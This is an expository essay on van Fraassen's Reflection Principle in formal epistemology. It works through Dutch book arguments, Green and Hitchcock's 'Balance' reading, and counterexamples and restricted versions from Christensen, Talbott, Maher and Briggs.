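# Green and Hitchcock's "Reflections on Reflection": what van Fraassen's principle demands and whether it can be defended

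## Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle and the betting argument for it

The Reflection Principle is a rule about how a rational person should regard her own future opinions. Roughly, if she supposes that tomorrow she will think rain on Sunday 70 percent likely, then on that supposition she should think it 70 percent likely now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the rule in *Belief and the Will* (1984) and defended it by arguing that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks it, whatever happens. Many philosophers have rejected the rule, the argument or both. In *Reflections on reflection* (1994), Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock addressed the prior question of what the rule requires.

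### Credences, fair bets and sure losses

The rule assumes that belief comes in degrees. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Credences determine which bets a person should consider fair. For example, someone with a credence of 0.3 in a proposition A should think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. They should be as willing to sell the ticket at that price as to buy it.

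People also have credences in one claim on the supposition that another is true. A person's conditional credence in A given B, written P(A | B), is her credence that A and B are both true, divided by her credence in B. Someone who is 40 percent confident that a Mars rover will launch, and 30 percent confident that it will launch and land safely, has a conditional credence of 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, that it will land safely given that it launches.

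The rover example comes from Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, who also imagine a friend with stranger opinions. He is 40 percent confident that the rover will launch and 60 percent confident that it will land. The rover cannot land without launching, so he should not be more confident of the landing than of the launch, and a bookie can profit from the mistake. The bookie pays the friend $45 for a promise of $100 if the rover launches, then charges him $55 for a promise of $100 if it lands. Both deals are good ones by the friend's own credences. Together they cost him $10 at the start, and he collects $100 only if the rover lands, in which case it has also launched and he owes the bookie $100. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair or better by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss. Anyone whose credences break the axioms of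 probability is open to one.

On the more persuasive reading, the sure loss matters because it shows that a person values the same prospects in two incompatible ways at once. The danger of meeting such a bookie matters less. The friend can refuse to bet, and a bookie who took the other side of each deal would give him a sure profit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* observes.

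Philosophers have tried to extend this reasoning to changes of belief. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt her old credences conditional on E as her new credences. The person who began at 40 and 30 percent should move to 75 percent on a safe landing once she hears that the rover has launched. Suppose she moves to 50 percent instead. Before the news, she would pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the rover lands safely and refunds her money if it never launches. After hearing of the launch, she would sell the bet for $50. She then loses $25 whether or not the rover lands, and a small side bet on the launch lets the bookie profit even if the rover never launches. A plan like this, which offers bets at different times and uses no information the bettor lacks, is called a Dutch strategy.

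### The principle and the horse race

In symbols, Reflection is the requirement that

P_t(A | p_{t+x}(A) = r) = r

where P_t stands for a person's credences now and p_{t+x}(A) for the credence in A that she will have at some later time. It is easy to misread this as a rule about keeping one's opinions steady. Both sides of the equation concern credences that she has at a single time, the present. She may change her mind completely tomorrow without breaking the rule. What she may not do is think today, "Suppose I end up at r; even so, the right figure is something else."

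Reflection also has a version in terms of averages. If Reflection holds for every credence a person might come to have, her present credence must equal the average of those possible future credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe a person who thinks her credence is equally likely to move to 0.6 or to 0.2, so her credence today should be 0.4.

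Van Fraassen's example is a horse race. A bettor has a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow morning her odds against a certain horse will be 2 to 1, meaning that she will then have a credence of 1/3 that it will win. She has a credence of 0.3 that her odds will be 2 to 1 and the horse will lose, which leaves 0.1 for those odds and a win. So her current credence that the horse will win, given that tomorrow her credence in a win will be 1/3, is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3.

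Tonight the bookie sells her three bets, each at the price that her own credences make fair.

| Bet | Pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if her odds tomorrow are 2 to 1 and the horse loses | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3/4 if her odds tomorrow are anything else | 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| 3 | 1/12 if her odds tomorrow are 2 to 1 | 1/12 × 0.4 = 1/30 |

She has spent 3/4 plus 1/30. If her odds in the morning are not 2 to 1, only Bet 2 pays, so she gets 3/4 back and is down 1/30. If her odds are 2 to 1, Bet 3 pays 1/12, and Bet 1 has become simply a bet that the horse will lose. Her credence that it will lose is now 2/3, so when the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 2/3, she thinks the price is fair and sells. She gets back 2/3 plus 1/12, which is 3/4, so she is again down 1/30 before the race is run.

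The figure of 1/12 is the gap between two prices for the same bet. Tonight she values a bet on the horse's losing at 3/4, supposing that her odds will be 2 to 1, but she can already see that in just that case she will sell it for 2/3. The bookie sells her the bet at the higher price and buys it back at the lower one. Bets 2 and 3 only spread his profit evenly over the possibilities. In general, if her conditional credence is x where Reflection requires r, her loss is the difference between x and r multiplied by her credence that she will arrive at r, so she loses nothing when x equals r.

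### What van Fraassen wanted from the principle

Van Fraassen wanted to leave room for people to believe theories that go beyond their evidence. Conditionalization leaves little room for this if it is a binding rule. If a scientist's credence in a theory is 0.8 conditional on everything she expects to observe, the rule never lets her believe the theory outright on the basis of those observations. The Dutch strategy described above seems to make the rule binding. But van Fraassen later pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this strategy works only against someone who has settled beforehand on a particular way of departing from conditionalization, because the bookie needs to know the departure to price the bets. Someone with no such plan can come to believe the theory outright without being exposed to the strategy.

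The horse-race bets work against anyone whose present conditional credences clash with a credence she thinks she might come to have, however she might come to have it and even if she has no plan for revising her credences. So Reflection can still be a constraint where conditionalization is not, because it governs only how she now regards the beliefs she may come to hold and leaves open what those beliefs will be.

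He also wanted to support a view about what people do when they state their opinions. A first-person statement of belief or credence, such as "it seems to me twice as likely as not that the horse will lose", is an avowal. According to descriptivism, someone who makes an avowal reports her psychological state, much as she does when she says "I have a headache". According to voluntarism, which van Fraassen favored, she undertakes a commitment, much as she does when she makes a promise. Reflection is hard to motivate on the descriptivist view, because tomorrow's credence is then one more fact about a person's psychology, and she can ask how well it tracks the truth. If avowals are commitments, refusing to stand behind the opinions she may come to hold looks more like bad faith. Van Fraassen concluded that anyone who accepts Reflection has a reason to be a voluntarist.

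Van Fraassen needed the betting argument because the principle is hard to believe on its own. Nobody treats other people's opinions the way it requires. If a stranger at the track puts the horse's chances at 1/3, a sensible person wonders what he knows and how often he has been right, and she may move towards his figure without automatically adopting it. Reflection forbids her to discount the opinion she will hold tomorrow in this way. The demand is most extreme in the case of certainty. If the scientist thinks she might become certain of her theory, then on the supposition that she does, she must be certain of it already. She must also give no credence to the possibility that she will become certain and be wrong, although most people have had that experience. Critics soon added cases in which someone foresees being drugged or forgetting something, where following the principle looks absurd.

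### Christensen's couple

David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) attacks the betting argument itself. He imagines shopping with his wife when his credence in rain today is 25 percent and hers is 50. A bookie offers him a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and loses him $3 if it rains, and he considers it fair. The bookie then finds Christensen's wife elsewhere in the shop and offers her a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and loses her $2 if it stays dry, which she also considers fair. The couple lose $1 overall either way, because they lose $3 and win $2 if it rains, and win $1 and lose $2 if it stays dry.

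Nobody would conclude that one of them has been unreasonable about the weather, yet the bookie has done to two people what van Fraassen's bookie does to one person on two days. The same can be done with the horse race. Suppose the husband buys the three bets, with his wife's odds replacing his own odds tomorrow, and the bookie buys Bet 1 back from her if her odds turn out to be 2 to 1. The household is then certain to lose 1/30. By van Fraassen's reasoning, the husband ought therefore to obey a principle that Christensen calls Solidarity, which says that his credence in A, supposing that his wife's credence in A is r, must be r. The same goes for her, so if they know each other's credences, they may never disagree about anything. Since reason plainly doesn't require Solidarity, Christensen infers that a sure loss spread over two sets of opinions doesn't show that either set is defective.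 This doesn't undermine the ordinary Dutch book argument, because there a single set of opinions produces the loss.

One reply is that the couple really are at fault. Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, says that he consults his wife before risking their joint savings, and that a couple who kept making such bets when they could easily talk would be irrational in an ordinary sense. Easwaran and Stern partly agree. In their example, a couple are shopping for dinner. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, he expects rain and buys a roast, and they end up with a ruined meal. People are under pressure to agree when they share a stake and can coordinate, but not otherwise, and the same holds for one person's earlier and later selves.

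This is a sensible point about dinner, but it gives little support to Reflection. Pressure to agree gives the couple a reason to settle on some common figure, or to buy pasta, which would suit any weather. It doesn't require the husband to adopt his wife's figure, whatever it is and however she reached it, but Solidarity does. Easwaran and Stern themselves deny that there is any general duty of coherence over time.

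The more serious problem with Christensen's objection is that if losses across two times prove nothing, the Dutch strategy against people who plan to violate conditionalization proves nothing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against him, but Christensen accepts the consequence. Others have looked for a flaw peculiar to the argument for Reflection. Briggs, in work that the encyclopedia summarizes, asks how the bookie's bets would have paid if the bettor's credences had been different. The four transactions that the bookie makes when the bettor's odds are 2 to 1 would have left her 19/30 ahead if her odds had been different and the horse had won. By contrast, someone who breaks the axioms of probability loses the bets made against her in every possible situation. Briggs concludes that a person who violates Reflection merely doubts her own future coherence, which is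 different from being incoherent. Mahtani has objected that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that the betting argument is weak because it assumes people are infallible about their own credences. Without that assumption, someone who violates Reflection but obeys conditionalization and the probability axioms faces no sure loss, while someone who plans to update by any rule other than conditionalization still does. Zollman and Dorst describe what the first kind of person might be like. She knows that if a fair coin lands heads she will become certain of heads, and that if it lands tails her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her credence is now 0.5, but she expects it to be 0.75 on average, so she violates Reflection. To still know all this tomorrow, she must be unsure what her credence is, since if she noticed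 that it was 0.5 she could infer tails.

Whether a bookie can exploit her depends on how the betting is set up. If she has to post prices and is known to post her credences, a price of 50 cents on heads reveals the result, so she either notices and corrects herself or loses money. If the bookie must fix all his bets and prices in advance, he cannot exploit her. And if her actions do not reliably follow her credences, Zollman and Dorst think it is unsettled what should even count as a Dutch book against her. These are gaps in the argument, but they do not affect van Fraassen's bettor, who knows her odds in the morning and sells at them. She does lose her 1/30, and the dispute about her is still Christensen's question of whether the loss shows anything wrong with what she thinks tonight.

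Van Fraassen (1995) offered a new argument for the principle that did not rely on Dutch books. In the earlier *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock take no position on whether Dutch strategies prove anything. They ask what a person must think of her future opinions to satisfy van Fraassen's equation, and answer that she must expect her errors in one direction to balance her errors in the other, but need not expect to be right.

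## Green and Hitchcock's reading: balanced error, not confidence

One of van Fraassen's own examples shows how little trust Reflection can require. A person knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/2 or 2/3, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her credence in heads is therefore the average, 7/12. She expects to learn nothing more before the toss, so she is sure that her credence will still be 7/12 tomorrow, even though she is equally sure that this is not the coin's chance.

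She satisfies Reflection all the same. When she supposes that her credence tomorrow will be 7/12, she supposes something she already takes for granted, so her credence in heads stays at 7/12, as the rule requires. (This assumes that she knows what her own credences are.)

In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock use the example to separate Reflection from a stronger demand that they call Confidence. Confidence requires a person to be certain that her later credence will match the objective chance, which is the probability an event has regardless of what anyone believes. The woman with the coin is certain that her later credence will not match it. Anyone who reads Reflection as a demand for Confidence will rightly find it arrogant, because hardly anyone could honestly meet that demand.

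### From Reflection to Balance

To say what Reflection does require, Green and Hitchcock need a rule that connects credences about chances with credences about events. They take one from David Lewis, whose *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* introduces it with a short questionnaire about a coin toss. If you are sure that the coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, Lewis says you should be 50 percent confident that it will. Your confidence should stay at 50 percent even if the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided that you somehow remain sure of the chance, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance. Your confidence should change once the toss is over and a reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads.

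Lewis calls the general rule the Principal Principle. Given that the objective chance of A is r, a person's credence in A should be r, as long as she has no inadmissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on whether A is true only by bearing on A's chance. The record of past tosses is admissible and the witness's report is not.

The derivation of Balance takes a few lines. Let P stand for a person's present credences, R for the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, and C_c for the proposition that the chance of A is c. By the ordinary laws of probability, her credence in A given R is an average over the possible chances:

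P(A | R) = Σ P(A | R and C_c) × P(C_c | R)

According to the Principal Principle, her credence in A should be c once she supposes that the chance is c, so c can replace the first factor:

P(A | R) = Σ c × P(C_c | R)

The next step is to subtract r from both sides. The credences P(C_c | R) add up to 1, so r can go inside the sum:

P(A | R) − r = Σ (c − r) × P(C_c | R)

If she satisfies Reflection, the left side is zero, and so is the right. The terms on the right are of two kinds. Where c is below r, her later credence overestimates the chance, and where c is above r, it underestimates it. For the sum to be zero, the two groups must cancel:

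Σ (r − c) × P(C_c | R), over chances below r = Σ (c − r) × P(C_c | R), over chances above r

Balance requires that, given a later credence of r, the amount by which an agent expects to overestimate the chance equals the amount by which she expects to underestimate it. These expectations are averages weighted by her credences. Confidence is the special case in which both amounts are zero because she gives no credence to any chance except r.

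For example, in the last item of Lewis's questionnaire, you are unsure of a coin's chance of landing heads and divide your credence among three possible values, which makes your credence in heads 0.62. Suppose you expect that credence to stay at 0.62.

| Chance of heads | Your credence in that chance | Error of 0.62 | Error × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 too high | 0.0594 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 too high | 0.0324 |
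| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.18 too low | 0.0918 |

The two overestimates add up to 0.0918, the same as the underestimate. Balance therefore holds, even though you are slightly more likely to be too low than too high and the three possible errors differ in size.

Balance leaves much room for error in the middle of the scale and very little at the ends. No chance is greater than 1, so a credence of 1 cannot be an underestimate. Balance then requires the expected overestimate to be zero too, which is Confidence again. A credence of 0.99 can be at most 0.01 too low, so given that later credence, a person who satisfies Balance can have a credence of at most 0.02 that the chance is 0.5 or lower. Green and Hitchcock's reading therefore does not help with the hardest case for Reflection, the scientist who thinks she might become certain of her theory.

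The two demands differ most over past events. Lewis holds that the past has no present chance of being other than it was, so the chance that it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday is now either 1 or 0. The demand for confidence would therefore forbid anyone to expect to be unsure whether it rained. The demand for balance allows someone to expect a later credence of 0.7, provided that her current credence in rain, on the supposition that she will have that later credence, is also 0.7.

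### Is a later credence admissible evidence?

The second line of the derivation applies the Principal Principle to someone who is also supposing R, which is legitimate only if R is admissible. Green and Hitchcock assume that R is admissible, meaning that a person's later credence gives her no information about A beyond information about A's chance.

Whether this is reasonable depends on which moment's chance one uses. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, chooses each turn by tossing a coin, and has a 42 percent chance of reaching the center by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed, and her chance has fallen to 26 percent. At 11:00, the news that her chance will be 26 percent at 11:30 is inadmissible, because it reveals that the first tosses went badly. News of what she will think at 11:30 could reveal the same thing. The derivation avoids this problem if it uses the chance at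 11:30, since what she thinks is by then part of history, and Lewis counts history up to a given time as admissible at that time "as a rule".

He adds the qualification because of seers and time travelers, whose present opinions might come directly from the future. A bettor who sets her odds at breakfast is not in that position. Lewis does not define admissibility, and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that the Principal Principle's content depends on a notion about which there is no agreement.

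The reading does not depend on settling this, because van Fraassen reached much the same view in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) without mentioning chance. He lets a person's later credence be off by some factor s, so that her present credence in A, given that factor and a later credence of x, is s times x. If she satisfies Reflection, the expected value of s is 1. In the two-coin example, s is 6/7 if the coin is fair and 8/7 if it is not, and the average is 1. He concludes that a person may foresee being careless or mistaken without violating Reflection, as long as she does not foresee that her failings will lead her away from the truth in a particular direction.

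### What the bettor in the horse race gets wrong

The bettor in van Fraassen's horse race does foresee this. If her odds tomorrow are 2 to 1, her credence that the horse will win will be 1/3, but her present credence on that supposition is 1/4. The third line of the derivation implies that she then expects to overestimate the horse's chance by 1/12, after subtracting any underestimates.

She can expect to overestimate the horse's chance on balance without being certain that she will. Perhaps she thinks that, if her odds are 2 to 1, the horse's chance is 1/6 with a credence of 3/4 and 1/2 with a credence of 1/4. Her expected overestimate is then 1/8 and her expected underestimate is 1/24, so her expected net error is 1/12. The bookie's sure profit is this net error multiplied by 0.4, her credence that her odds will be 2 to 1, which comes to 1/30.

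Green and Hitchcock also describe Balance, in what they call a loose gloss, as the condition that one expects to overestimate as much as one underestimates. This condition would be too weak if it were applied without supposing a particular later credence. In an example that is not theirs, a woman will give rain on Sunday a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, and she now thinks the two equally likely. She also thinks that the chance of rain will be 0.8 if she says 0.9, and 0.2 if she says 0.1. She expects to be 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, so her errors cancel overall. Even the averaged version of Reflection holds, since her current credence in rain and the average of her possible later credences are both 0.5.

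But she violates Reflection at both values. Her credence in rain is 0.8 supposing that she will say 0.9, and 0.2 supposing that she will say 0.1. Her fault is that she will be too extreme either way, and a bookie can exploit it. Tonight she sells him, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she says 0.9 and it rains. She buys two tickets from him: one for 10 cents that pays $1 if she says 0.1 and it rains, and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if she says 0.9. All three prices are fair by her credences, and she is now down 20 cents. If she says 0.9 in the morning, she collects $1 on the 50-cent ticket and pays 90 cents to buy back the ticket she sold. If she says 0.1, she sells her rain ticket for 10 cents. Either way she has lost 10 cents before Sunday.

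So Balance has to hold separately for each credence she might come to have. It also implies that she should correct her fault by saying 0.8 where she would have said 0.9, and 0.2 where she would have said 0.1.

### Rational Joe

Balance restates Reflection in terms of error, but doesn't by itself give a reason to obey it. Green and Hitchcock offer a reason on the descriptivist's behalf, based on an account of what a sensible person is like. Jordan Howard Sobel had already connected Reflection with ideal thinkers, by which he meant thinkers who reason perfectly and are sure they will continue to. Such thinkers would obviously trust their future opinions, but their example has little bearing on people who know that they make mistakes.

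Green and Hitchcock's own model is a milder figure called Rational Joe. He avoids obvious blunders, such as offering 2 to 1 odds on both sides of a coin toss, which would guarantee a $1 profit to anyone who staked $1 on each side. His credences usually fit his evidence. He sometimes gives the evidence too much or too little weight, but he corrects such errors when he notices them, and he expects to go on doing so.

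Suppose Joe is irreflective, meaning that he violates Reflection for some proposition and some credence he might come to have. For example, he thinks tonight that if he gives the horse a credence of 1/3 in the morning, he will on average be 1/12 too high. He then knows the direction and size of a bias in his own judgment. When he finds himself inclined towards 1/3 in the morning, he can recall this bias and lower his credence to 1/4. If he stays at 1/3, he has failed to correct a bias that he recognizes, so he is no longer Rational Joe. So when Joe supposes tonight that he will settle on 1/3, he should suppose that he will already have made whatever corrections he knows how to make. On that supposition, he has no reason to prefer 1/4.

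The argument concerns the credence that Joe settles on, which may differ from his first inclination. Van Fraassen describes the same kind of adjustment in people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains. As their chilblains get worse, they start waiting for greater pain before they predict rain, often without deliberate calculation. In *Second Guessing*, Roush develops a general framework for using information about the reliability of one's own judgment, and defends it by appeal to the Principal Principle, which Green and Hitchcock also use to derive Balance.

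If Joe has a definite credence in A on the supposition that he will arrive at r, then either it equals r or he expects a net error of a definite size in a definite direction. If his credences were vague, he could avoid both options by having no idea which way his errors run, but this form of Reflection applies to people with precise credences. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, regards the cancelling of Joe's expected errors as a lucky coincidence, but it depends less on luck if Joe removes every imbalance he can detect.

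Joe need not trust anyone else in the same way. If he knows that his wife tends to overestimate the chance of rain, he can allow for that when she tells him her credence, but noticing her bias doesn't correct her opinion. He can therefore expect her credence to be too high without having failed to correct his own. She may also lack evidence that he has, such as the weather radar, which would give him a good reason not to adopt her credence. Tomorrow's Joe, unless he forgets something, will have all the evidence Joe has today and perhaps more. Joe may still come to trust a forecaster's credences exactly as he trusts his own, but he would need to learn from her record that her errors balance. This is why a sensible person can satisfy Reflection and reject Solidarity, the rule that spouses should adopt each other's credences.

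None of this requires avowals to be commitments. Van Fraassen worried that a descriptivist is free to ask how well tomorrow's credence will track the truth. Joe can ask this, and he answers that he will probably be wrong to some extent but knows of no adjustment that would improve his credence. A descriptivist can accept the duty to correct known errors as readily as anyone else. It applies to a cook who knows her oven runs hot just as it does to a bettor who knows she overrates horses.

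The account thus explains why Reflection holds for someone like Joe, and it removes one of van Fraassen's main reasons for thinking that anyone who accepts the principle should be a voluntarist. But it works only to the extent that Joe can correct for his bias. In the morning he has to remember what he knows tonight about the bias and be able to act on it. Someone who expects to lose either ability can foresee an error without being able to prevent it, and Joe's example gives that person no reason to satisfy Reflection.

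## Cases against Reflection and the restricted versions offered in reply

The best-known counterexamples to Reflection concern people who foresee an error and cannot prevent it. David Christensen, in the paper that introduced the betting couple, imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman is sure that she will have taken LSQ by tomorrow. She is then sure that tomorrow she will be 99 percent confident that she can fly, so Reflection requires her to be that confident today, while she is still sober.

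William Talbott's example, also from 1991, relies on ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. A man is eating spaghetti and is certain that he is. He knows that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner and will know only that he eats spaghetti about one night in ten. His credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1. Reflection therefore requires him to have a credence of 0.1 now, while he is eating it.

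Talbott's case counts against Reflection even if the principle is meant only for people who expect to stay rational, a restriction that a defender could use to set LSQ aside. In a year, 0.1 will be exactly the credence that the man's evidence supports. He has no duty to remember every dinner, and he will reason as well as he does now, but from less information.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even when their later evidence does not. Someone who drops such beliefs can foresee that her opinions will become less accurate. The diner is not at fault by this standard, because he loses the belief along with the memory and so cannot keep it.

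Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, uses another drug to show that Reflection also gives bad advice about what to do. A bookie will pay a woman $1 if she calls a fair coin correctly and charge her $2 if she calls it wrongly, so she sensibly declines to bet. A free and harmless pill would make her certain of heads or certain of tails, and she can't predict which. If she satisfies Reflection, she thinks whichever side she becomes certain of will come up, so she should take the pill and bet, expecting to win $1. In fact she would be calling the coin at random and losing 50 cents on average.

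Rational Joe corrects any bias he can detect, so when he settles on a credence, that is a sign that he has made his corrections. This gives him a reason to satisfy Reflection that neither Christensen's nor Talbott's character has. Suppose the woman in the LSQ case merely suspects that somebody will slip the drug into her tea. In the morning she might remember her suspicion, notice how confident she is about flying, and discount the feeling. But then her credence would not be 0.99, so to suppose tonight that it will be 0.99 is to suppose that the drug will have stopped her from correcting it.

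The diner knows tonight that next year his credence that he had spaghetti will be 0.1, which is 0.9 too low. To correct the error then, he would have to remember that 0.1 is too low, which would mean remembering that he had spaghetti. He could write himself a note, but it isn't irrational to keep no record of one's dinners. He therefore isn't leaving a known bias uncorrected, because by the time he could correct it he no longer knows about it.

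### Reflection as a norm with exceptions

Green and Hitchcock think that Reflection can survive such cases. They distinguish prudential reasons for a belief, which concern the benefits of holding it, from epistemic reasons, which concern its truth. This distinction handles some odd cases. Maher imagines a superior being who gives eternal bliss only to people who are certain that pigs can fly. A person who believes this has an excellent prudential reason to take a drug that would make her certain, but no epistemic reason to think that pigs can fly. The distinction helps less with the diner, who has an epistemic reason to ignore his later opinion because he can see the spaghetti.

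Their more important suggestion is that an epistemic norm may hold only other things being equal, as the early twentieth-century British moral philosopher W. D. Ross said of moral duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend ought to turn up, but she may break the promise to help accident victims, and this exception doesn't show that promises carry no weight. Similarly, people might have a standing obligation to trust their future opinions that gives way when they expect to be affected by a drug or a memory lapse.

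A norm of this kind says little until someone specifies which things have to be equal. Green and Hitchcock's candidate is a set of five conditions from Maher. He compares two acts, one of which might lead to a change in credence that violates Reflection. Call this the risky act and the other the safe one. The conditions are:

1. Any change in credence after the safe act would satisfy Reflection.
2. The acts affect expected utility only through their influence on which later choices maximize it.
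3. Anything the person would learn about the relevant facts from the risky act, she would also learn from the safe one.
4. Neither act has any causal influence on those facts.
5. Neither act is evidence for events that it has no tendency to cause.

Maher proves that when a person knows all five conditions hold, the expected utility of the safe act is at least as high as that of the risky act, and sometimes higher. The coin pill meets all five, and refusing it is better by 50 cents. The pill that brings eternal bliss fails the second condition.

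Another of Maher's examples fails the third. A woman is 90 percent confident that a magician called Persi knows how a coin will land, but he is so persuasive that if she talks to him, she will become certain of whatever he tells her. Talking to him will therefore make her overconfident, but it is her only way of learning anything about the coin. Maher calculates that, at the odds in the earlier bet, talking to Persi is worth 70 cents to her on average, so she should do it.

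These conditions are poorly suited to the use Green and Hitchcock make of them. They specify when it is irrational to *bring about* a change in credence that violates Reflection, but Maher himself holds that it is not irrational to have credences that violate it. If keeping a diary had no drawbacks for the diner, the theorem would support keeping one, but it would give him no reason to lower his present credence to 0.1 if he had no diary. The first condition also mentions Reflection, so a person has to know which changes satisfy the principle before she can apply the conditions.

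The comparison with Ross could hold without Maher's conditions, since Ross didn't think any general rule settles which duty prevails. But a defender of Reflection would still need to explain why people have any obligation to trust their future opinions. The cases so far suggest that, for people unlike Joe, the obligation depends on expecting those opinions to be good.

### Briggs's objections

One of Briggs's three complaints about Green and Hitchcock's reply is that Joe is a bad model for most people, who notice faults in their own thinking that they suspect they can't correct. Similarly, ordinary people would behave badly if they never apologized, even if angels never need to.

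A person can violate Reflection even if nothing goes wrong. She only has to give some credence to the possibility that something will, and admitting one's own fallibility is hardly a fault. Briggs retells an example from Frank Arntzenius in which monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveler will go to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. She is sent through the mountains, and as she walks she is certain of her route. Nobody ever tampers with her memory. But when she arrives she will have the same memories she would have had if she had gone by sea, so her credence that she came through the mountains will fall to 1/2. She can foresee this drop while she is still walking, but it should not change her credence now.

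Green and Hitchcock could extend their exceptions to people who merely suspect trouble, but nearly everyone suspects a little trouble nearly all the time, so the norm would hardly ever apply.

Briggs's remaining complaint is that if the betting argument fails whenever an exception applies, someone should say which step fails. If the argument still holds in those cases, a person can apparently escape its conclusion by citing special circumstances, and might escape the similar argument for conditionalization in the same way. Green and Hitchcock had set aside whether the argument is sound, so Briggs has identified something they left undone more than an error.

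### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs proposes to build the exceptions into the principle. Let P stand for a person's present credences, p for her later ones, and R for the supposition that her later credence in A will be r. Qualified Reflection is the rule that

P(A | R) = r

provided that, for every proposition B that might be the whole of what she learns in the meantime,

(i) P(p(A | B) = P(A | B)) = 1

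(ii) P(B | p(B) = 1) = 1

First, the agent must be certain that she will update by conditionalization, at least where A is concerned. Second, she must be certain that her evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her present credences, that she will receive exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence, and that she is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

Given all this, the rule follows from the laws of probability. If she is sure to conditionalize on true evidence, she will arrive at r only by learning some proposition B such that her current credence in A given B is r. Supposing that she will arrive at r therefore means supposing that one of these propositions is true, though she doesn't know which. Her credence in A is r given each of them, so it is also r given that one of them is true.

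The LSQ case violates the first condition if the drug makes the woman misjudge her evidence, and the second if it gives her false evidence. The diner case violates the first condition, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1 and the diner knows that his credence will drop from 1 to 0.1.

Some alleged counterexamples still fall under the rule. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. It may seem that she should keep believing her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs replies that she should take the prospect of this evidence into account now if she expects it to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly.

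Van Fraassen argued that anyone who conditionalizes must also satisfy Reflection. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, denies that either principle entails the other. Suppose the pill the woman believes is LSQ is really a mint. She will conditionalize correctly tomorrow, but she violates Reflection today because she expects the pill to work. Conversely, a person may satisfy Reflection by trusting her future judgment completely, then update incorrectly. Rescorla explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that van Fraassen's argument succeeds only if the agent is certain both that she will conditionalize and that she will then know her own credences.

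Few people are ever certain of this much, so Briggs adds a principle that allows for degrees of doubt. Distorted Reflection is the rule that

P(A | R) = r − D_r

where

D_r = Σ (r − P(A | B and R)) × P(B | R)

and the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence. D_r is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. It is negative if she expects r to be too low.

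Persi provides an example. Suppose he speaks slowly when he knows how the coin will land and quickly when he is guessing, but the woman will believe him completely either way. On the supposition that she ends up certain of heads, she is 90 percent confident that he will have said "heads" slowly, in which case certainty is the right response. She is 10 percent confident that he will have said it quickly, in which case her credence should be 0.5 and she will be 0.5 too high. So D_r is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and her present credence in heads, supposing that she will become certain of it, should be 0.95. (Maher puts it at 0.9, but this overlooks the fact that Persi's guesses will be right half the time. With the correction, talking to him is worth 85 cents.)

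For the diner, r is 0.1 and D_r is 0.1 − 1, or −0.9, so he remains certain that he is eating spaghetti.

Distorted Reflection holds for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, because D_r always equals r minus P(A | R). It is therefore a way to calculate P(A | R) and, like Bayes's theorem, requires nothing beyond obeying those laws. It is also closely related to Balance, Green and Hitchcock's condition that expected errors cancel. Green and Hitchcock break down the gap between r and P(A | R) by the possible chances of A, while Briggs breaks it down by the possible evidence. In both cases Reflection holds when the gap is zero. Briggs adds an account of when a person should expect the gap to be zero or close to zero, which is when she expects to conditionalize on true evidence, or nearly so.

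### What the bookie's profit reveals

The bookie can still make money from both people. If the woman who expects to take LSQ has a credence of 0.01 today that she will be able to fly, she will sell the bookie, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can. Tomorrow she will buy it back for 99 cents. The diner will pay $1 tonight for a ticket that pays $1 if he is eating spaghetti, and in a year he will sell it back for 10 cents.

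Maher thinks such people can protect themselves by looking ahead. If the woman knows the bookie will return tomorrow, she can see that today's trade will end up costing her 98 cents, so she should refuse it even though the price is fair by her present credences. If she thinks he probably won't return, she may reasonably take the small risk. Either way, her credences do not commit her to a sure loss. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply to this argument compelling and accepts that the bookie can guarantee himself a profit, which leaves the question of what that profit shows.

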